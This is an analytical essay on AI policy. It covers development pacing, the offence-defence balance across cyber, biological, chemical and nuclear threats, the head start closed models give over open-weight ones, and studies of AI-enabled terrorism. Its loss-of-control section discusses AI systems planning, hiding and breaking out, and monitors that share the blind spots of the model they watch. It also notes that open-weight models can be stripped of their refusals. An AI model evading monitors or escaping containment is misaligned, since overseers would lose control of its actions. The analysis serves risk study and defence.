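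A different objection concerns rivalry with China: if American companies slow down and Chinese ones don't, the most capable models might eventually come from companies outside the agreement. Suppose the leader takes 4.5 months per generation because it finishes its safety work, and a rival six months behind takes 3 months because it skips that work. The rival would catch up after 18 months. The slowdown would have provided some safety at first, but the world would still end up with unsafe models.

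The calculation assumes that the rival can keep up that speed on its own. A rival that gets much of its knowledge from the leader's published work and products would slow down as it caught up. It would also need enough advanced chips, which is why Amodei wants to keep American export controls while seeking cooperation with China on safety. He shares the concern about authoritarian states building powerful AI first, which is one reason he rejects a complete stop. The objection is strongest against a long slowdown by one country, and weaker against a wait of a few weeks or an agreement that China joins and others can verify.

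Some people also suspect that companies talk about danger because it is good for business. Tech Trenches points out that Amodei's second essay appeared 11 days after Anthropic listed its shares, and that the shares rose about 7% on the morning the delay made headlines. A change to stock indexes may explain some of that rise. Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its prospectus. The company released its latest commercial models on schedule, and it alone decides when its safety work is good enough. Mowshowitz notes that the prospectus also says the call for pacing "does not describe our own model development or release timelines".

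A warning can be true even if the company giving it profits. Pachocki's losses and the July attack don't depend on Anthropic's motives, and OpenAI gave its competitors useful information by publishing its record. Tech Trenches believes that Anthropic did move something, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Its more practical complaint is that nobody outside the company saw the original pretraining date or can tell when pretraining begins. Anthropic could answer that by letting its embedded evaluators publish both dates, along with their judgement of what the company did with the extra weeks.

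## How attack and defence scale in each domain

A slower pace would give safety researchers more time, but each new model would still help both attackers and defenders. Which side gains more depends on the offence-defence balance, meaning how much a defender must spend to offset a given effort by an attacker. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) argued in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* that this balance can reverse as both sides invest more, even if neither pulls ahead. On this view, the balance is not a fixed property of a technology, though people often treat it as one, as when they say that hackers always have the advantage because they need only one way in.

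### Gaps and saturation

A wall along half of a country's border is nearly useless, because an invader can go round it. If the country spends twice as much and closes the gap, its defences become far more than twice as good. In 1940 Germany invaded France by going round the Maginot Line, which France had not extended along the Belgian border, partly because of the cost.

Garfinkel and Dafoe found the same pattern in simple models of ground invasions and of the hunt for unknown software flaws. When both sides are weak, the defender leaves most points uncovered, so extra effort on both sides mostly helps the attacker, who can choose where to strike. But the number of points is finite. A defender who keeps investing eventually covers nearly all of them, and from then on extra effort on both sides helps the defence. The pattern appears whenever four conditions hold:

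- an attack on a fully defended point fails;
- with enough investment, the defender can fully defend every point;
- with less investment, the attacker can usually find a point that the defender has covered poorly;
- the attacker gains something by getting through at one point, and nothing by failing everywhere.

Missile defence probably breaks the second condition. Suppose a warship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile, and each interceptor has an 80% chance of hitting. If an enemy fires ten missiles, two get through on average. If it fires 100 and the ship fires 100 interceptors, 20 get through. Both sides have spent ten times as much, and the ship is much worse off. Enough interceptors to leave no gaps would solve the problem, but they would get in one another's way. However much both sides already invest, further growth therefore seems to favour the attacker.

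AI can raise both sides' effort without either spending more. A tool that finds twice as many flaws in an hour has the same effect as hiring twice as many people. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a British government finding that, over 18 months, the best public models went from making almost no progress on a simulated attack on a company to completing more than half of it. A full attempt cost about £65. Defenders can buy effort at that price too, so the outcome depends on which part of the curve they are on.

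### A simplified model of the search for flaws

The following model is a simplified version of Garfinkel and Dafoe's, with invented numbers. A program has *n* flaws. The attacker and the defender each find any given flaw with probability *p*, independently of each other. The defender patches every flaw it finds, and the attacker needs just one that the defender missed. For each flaw, the chance that only the attacker has found it is *p*(1 − *p*), so:

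*chance of a successful attack = 1 − (1 − p(1 − p))^n*

The table gives the result for a program with ten flaws. The last two columns cover cases where some patches never reach the computer under attack.

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | All patches installed | 80% installed | 50% installed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 61% | 62% | 63% |
| 50% | 94% | 97% | 99% |
| 90% | 61% | 95% | over 99% |
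| 99% | 9% | 90% | over 99% |

If every patch is installed, better flaw-finding tools help the attacker until each side finds half the flaws, and after that they help the defender. When both sides find 99% of the flaws, the attack usually fails. But if 20% of the patches are missing, the attacker still succeeds 90% of the time, because about two of the ten flaws remain open however well the defender searches. If half or more of the patches are missing, every improvement in flaw-finding helps the attacker.

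Murphy and Stone raise a similar objection, that Garfinkel and Dafoe's argument assumes defenders will invest more as a threat grows, which many companies don't do. The figures suggest that these companies would benefit more from faster installation of fixes than from a better tool for finding flaws.

The number of flaws also matters a great deal. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox. If a program had that many flaws, each side found 99% of them and every patch got installed, the attacker would still have a 93% chance of finding one that the defender had missed. That chance would fall to 10% only if each side found about 99.96%. So the point at which defence wins may be much further off for large programs than the ten-flaw example suggests.

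Other assumptions make the model too pessimistic. Many attacks need several flaws in sequence, and Stuxnet used four that were previously unknown. If the attacker in the ten-flaw example needed four, the attacker's chance of success when each side finds half the flaws would fall from 94% to 22%. This is a good reason to put several layers of security between an intruder and anything valuable.

The two sides may also find the same flaws, which helps the defender, who patches the flaws it finds. If they always found the same ones, the attacker would have none left to use. Garfinkel and Dafoe thought automated tools might find the same flaws more often than human experts do. The best study of human researchers they could find was inconclusive, but it suggested that people rarely find flaws that others have already found. Two companies running the same AI model on the same code might well find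 the same flaws, and measuring how often this happens would be an easy way to improve the forecast.

Real programs keep changing. Woodward and Rogoyski note that people with little coding expertise now use AI to write software that ends up in company systems, and Murphy and Stone point out that even a repair can introduce a new flaw. In the long run, defenders win only if they find most flaws faster than programmers and their AI tools add them.

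It's hard to say where software is on the curve today. Even the best system in DARPA's 2025 contest missed many of the planted flaws, so defenders were still well short of covering nearly all of them. Models have improved a lot since then, so the companies with the best tools and the fastest updates may already be on the favourable side. Woodward and Rogoyski similarly argue, from the evidence on attacks and defences, that well-resourced defenders may gain from AI while others fall further behind.

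### Why biology is harder to defend

Garfinkel and Dafoe left attacks with pathogens to future work, but their conditions help explain why the software model fits biology poorly. Defenders have no finite list of dangerous pathogens to work through. A vaccine against one may do nothing against the next, and even a good vaccine leaves some people unprotected. A software company can copy a patch a billion times for almost nothing, whereas vaccinating a billion people takes at least a billion doses, which require factories, staff and months of work.

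Bengio and colleagues mention a study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it. This is probably *Exploring the Offense-Defense Balance of Biology*, which Casey Aveggio and colleagues published at RAND in August 2025. According to *Asymmetries in Biosecurity*, a commentary on RAND's work, Aveggio's team concluded that biology today favours the attacker. Moulange writes in *Defensive acceleration needs execution, not just good intentions* that they found five broad asymmetries between attack and defence, four of which favour attackers. Moulange, who was in the writing group for Bengio's report, calls their study the most detailed investigation of the question he has seen.

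One of the four is the time a pathogen takes to spread. Suppose an attacker infects 100 people and cases double every week. After 14 weeks there would be about 1.6 million cases, even if the attacker did nothing more. Even if a vaccine were ready within those 14 weeks, far sooner than the one for Covid-19, most people would still be waiting for a dose. In practice, people would start to avoid one another, which would slow the growth, but this defence is itself disruptive.

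Counting asymmetries doesn't show how large the advantage is, since one big asymmetry could outweigh four small ones. The result also depends on whether the comparison includes the difficulty of making a weapon. Defending a population against a contagious weapon may cost far more than releasing it, but almost nobody may be able to make one, so offence can have the advantage in biology without attacks being common. AI would raise the risk most by removing the barriers to making such a weapon, because defences against its release are weak.

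Moulange argues that these asymmetries make it much harder to develop technology that favours defence. That is a problem for "defensive acceleration", the programmer Vitalik Buterin's proposal to speed up protective technologies ahead of dangerous ones. Amodei is a little more hopeful. *You don't understand the offense defense balance pt 1* quotes him accepting that there is an asymmetry in biology but calling it "conceivable" that better technology could shift the balance towards defence.

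If that happens, it will probably be through defences that don't depend on a list of pathogens. Unlike possible viruses, the buildings that need air filters and the companies that sell synthetic DNA are limited in number, so a government could in principle cover nearly all of them. That would come much closer to meeting Garfinkel and Dafoe's second condition. Attackers also learn nothing useful from filters, whereas they could learn from much of the research on pathogens.

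### Chemical weapons, nuclear weapons and loss of control

There is no finite list of chemical weapons either, but their harm is mostly local because the poison doesn't multiply. AI might therefore make chemical attacks more frequent without making any single attack much larger.

Defenders come closest to having covered every point in the nuclear domain, because governments keep bomb material at a limited number of sites that they can guard. Guarding these sites protects against groups that have no material, but not against a nuclear-armed government that acts on a false warning.

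In loss of control, the "attacker" is an AI system, and the defender increasingly relies on similar systems to monitor it. Better models make better monitors, so the defence improves along with the threat. But a monitor may share the blind spots of the model it is monitoring, especially if both come from the same company. Suppose a monitor misses 5% of dangerous actions. Adding a second monitor that makes unrelated mistakes would cut the misses to 0.25%, but adding a copy that makes the same mistakes would leave them at 5%. Overlap between the two sides therefore helps the AI system that the defender is trying to contain, whereas in the search for software flaws it helps the defender.

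The developer, as defender, also has advantages that defenders lack in the other domains. It can read its agents' reasoning, switch them off and decide in advance what they may do. Bengio and colleagues identify three features of a system's surroundings that affect the risk: how critical the systems it deals with are, what resources it can reach and what actions it is allowed to take. Unlike a bank facing a criminal, a developer can set all three for its own agent. These advantages largely disappear once agents run on computers that the developer doesn't control.

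The table compares the domains. For loss of control, the attacker is the AI system itself.

| Domain | Attacker's main barrier | What AI changes for attackers | What AI changes for defenders | How fast defences reach people | Does harm spread by itself? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Skilled labour | Cheaper and faster attempts on more targets | Faster discovery and repair of flaws | Days for some cloud services, months or never for many organisations | Sometimes, through worms and shared suppliers |
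| Biological weapons | Laboratory skill, materials and scientific judgement | Advice, troubleshooting and new designs | Quicker vaccine design and analysis of samples | Months to years, unless already in place | Yes, if the pathogen is contagious |
| Chemical weapons | Producing and delivering large amounts | Help with design and planning | Better detection of unfamiliar chemicals | Too late for many victims unless antidotes and equipment are nearby | No |
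| Nuclear weapons | Getting uranium or plutonium | Little for terrorists, more for governments with nuclear plants | Help with verifying treaties and securing systems | Guards are already in place, but little protects people near an explosion | The explosion doesn't, but escalation and soot can |
| Loss of control | Containment, monitoring and shutdown | Greater ability to plan, hide and break out | Better monitors, which may share the same weaknesses | Seconds or minutes if the developer controls the machines, much longer if it doesn't | Possibly, if agents can copy themselves |

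Attacks are most dangerous when the harm spreads by itself and the defence arrives slowly. Both are true of contagious pathogens, so a small improvement in attackers' abilities matters more in biology than in chemistry. Cyberattacks can spread even faster than a biological virus, but software suppliers can send out a patch within hours, and people can rebuild damaged computers.

Some writers doubt that technology changes the balance between attack and defence much. Maxwell Tabarrok has pointed to a graph of death rates from conflict over several centuries, which shows no clear long-run trend despite enormous changes in weapons. *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”* finds this stability interesting but objects that deaths in conflict don't measure the balance. The First World War supports the objection, since machine guns and barbed wire gave defenders the advantage and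 millions died partly because neither side could break through. A record of wars between states also provides little evidence about terrorists with pathogens, and none about AI systems that escape.

### How long defenders keep their head start

An AI company can give defenders a strong model before attackers get anything as good. NCC Group's *International AI Safety Report*, a security consultancy's response to the report of that name, lists this among defenders' fundamental advantages. It says attackers can't use the best models as freely because they have to hide what they are doing. It adds that defenders share what they learn, whereas the best attack tools stay secret and so don't end up in training data. The firm sells defensive services, but its argument about access fits the Artex attacks, in which most of the intruders the FBI examined used cheap Chinese models. Those models were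 still good enough to get into many organisations, so the advantage is limited.

The head start lasts until an open-weight model catches up. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues estimated the lag at less than a year on prominent tests. Casper later estimated it at about six months. He told the Harvard Gazette that people might expect an open-weight model with the hacking skills of Mythos 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol by around Christmas 2026.

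A July test described by Woodward and Rogoyski illustrates the gap between open-weight and closed models. The British and American governments' AI institutes tested Kimi K3, a new model from the Chinese company Moonshot whose weights were about to become public. On a set of 41 recent flaws in browser software, K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for the previous best open-weight model. The most capable closed models achieved the most serious kind of break-in on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, while K3 never did. On a simulated company network, K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the strongest closed models did so six or seven times in ten. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so the results compare what the models are capable of, not what an ordinary customer could get them to do. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

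Attempts are cheap, so an attacker can compensate for K3's success rate of one in ten by repeating them. If each attempt were independent, someone who ran K3 ten times would have a 65% chance of at least one success, about the same as a single run of a leading closed model. A real target might notice the failed attempts, however. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said in March that attacks by the models of the time were noisy and fairly easy to detect. Good monitoring could therefore preserve much of the gap between K3 and the closed model, though organisations without monitoring would not benefit.

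Woodward and Rogoyski judge that the gap in hacking skills is real but narrowing. Their view is consistent with Casper's estimate but doesn't confirm his date.

To make an open-weight model safer, its developer can leave harmful examples out of the training data. Bengio and colleagues report that this can be ten times as effective as defences added later at preventing people from retraining the model for harm. It may work better for biology than for hacking, because a model needs much the same skills to find a flaw in a program as to write the program well, and a company can't remove them all without making a poor coding assistant. Detailed knowledge of dangerous viruses is easier to separate from what most customers want.

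### What defenders can do with the time

The ten-flaw model gives a rough estimate of how much a head start helps defenders. Suppose the defender's AI model finds 90% of flaws and the attacker's open-weight model finds 50%. If every patch gets installed, the attacker has a 40% chance of success. Once open-weight models also find 90%, the chance rises to 61%, but if defenders have meanwhile moved on to a model that finds 99%, it is only 9%. Defenders therefore keep their advantage only if they keep getting each new model early. If only 80% of patches get installed, the attacker's chance in the first case is 78% instead of 40%, so slow installation can more than cancel the benefit of the head start.

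Defenders also have little time. If the lag is six months and a company takes three months to install a patch, only three months remain to find the flaw, check it and write the patch. Many of the volunteer maintainers in Project Glasswing needed longer. Bengio and colleagues write that there are no standard ways to check the quality of AI security tools, so hospitals, power companies and others that need very reliable systems adopt them slowly. Attackers can use a tool even if it fails half the time.

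Theft of a model's weights could suddenly end the head start, because the thief could run the model without its safeguards months before any open-weight model matched it. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed theft of this kind as of December 2025, but they cite research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers.

Open-weight models also help some defenders. Hugging Face needed one to investigate the July attack, and companies outside the United States learned in June that the US government can cut off access to a closed model within days. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend open-weight models as one safeguard against this, but warn that China could restrict its companies' future releases. A good open-weight model may be the first useful tool for defenders who can't afford or obtain the best closed models.

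A six-month head start helps defenders less in biology. It is long enough to update DNA-screening software, as researchers did before publishing their tests of it with AI-designed proteins, but not to build vaccine factories or put air filters in millions of buildings. An open-weight release is also permanent, so if a future model could guide a novice through making a virus, that ability would remain available while the defences were being built.

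One way to decide whether to release such a model is to ask how much risk it would add to what existing models and other technology already pose. Bengio and colleagues describe this test but point out that small increases can add up. If each of ten releases raised the risk by 10% compared with the model before it, each increase might look acceptable, but together they would multiply the risk by about 2.6.

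### Terrorists and open-weight models

The 2026 study of AI-enabled terrorism from Harvard's Belfer Center is a "pre-mortem", in which researchers imagined that a major attack had happened and worked out how it might have come about. They wanted to find ways to prevent such an attack, or at least a second and third. Casper, one of the researchers, expects a very large attack to involve either an open-weight model or a closed one with poor safeguards.

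Casper told the Harvard Gazette that the best safeguards for closed models are expensive, since training a model to resist trick questions can take more than a million hours of computing on specialised chips. The safeguards also make the model less useful, because a model that can help with legitimate virology can probably help with dangerous virology too. A company in a hurry has reasons to skip some of this work, so Casper worries about less careful developers as well as those who release open models.

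CTC Sentinel (2026), a journal from the US Military Academy at West Point, describes a test that supports his concern about open-weight models. Tech Against Terrorism compared how readily major closed and open-weight models would help terrorists, and how useful that help would be in practice. The results of its pilot were poor overall. Open-weight models that users had altered to remove their refusals had almost no safeguards left. This is good evidence that such a model will answer, but its advice can still be bad, as novices found in the Cambridge laboratory trial.

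Casper sees credible risks "within months, or a year or two, if not now". He mentions an attack in India in which people had consulted AI models about making poisons such as ricin. The case shows that people are interested in using AI this way, but not that the models made a difference. His broader claim that "something's eventually going to happen" is hard to dispute but not very useful, because it would be true whether an attack came next year or in 2060. He thinks governments can affect how often such attacks happen and how well people get through them.

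*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, agrees that terrorists will rely mostly on commercial and open-weight models, but expects the effect to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary", with propaganda and recruitment among the most important uses. It cites the complaint that many claims about AI and terrorism are shaped more by worst cases than by demonstrated use. The paper's assessment fits the record so far and is probably the better guide to what most terrorist groups will do with AI.

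The two studies are compatible, because the typical use of a technology can be very different from its most harmful use. Suppose that 999 terrorist groups in 1,000 use AI only to write propaganda, and one uses it in an attack that kills 500 people. A survey would show almost nothing except propaganda, but the one exception could account for most of the deaths.
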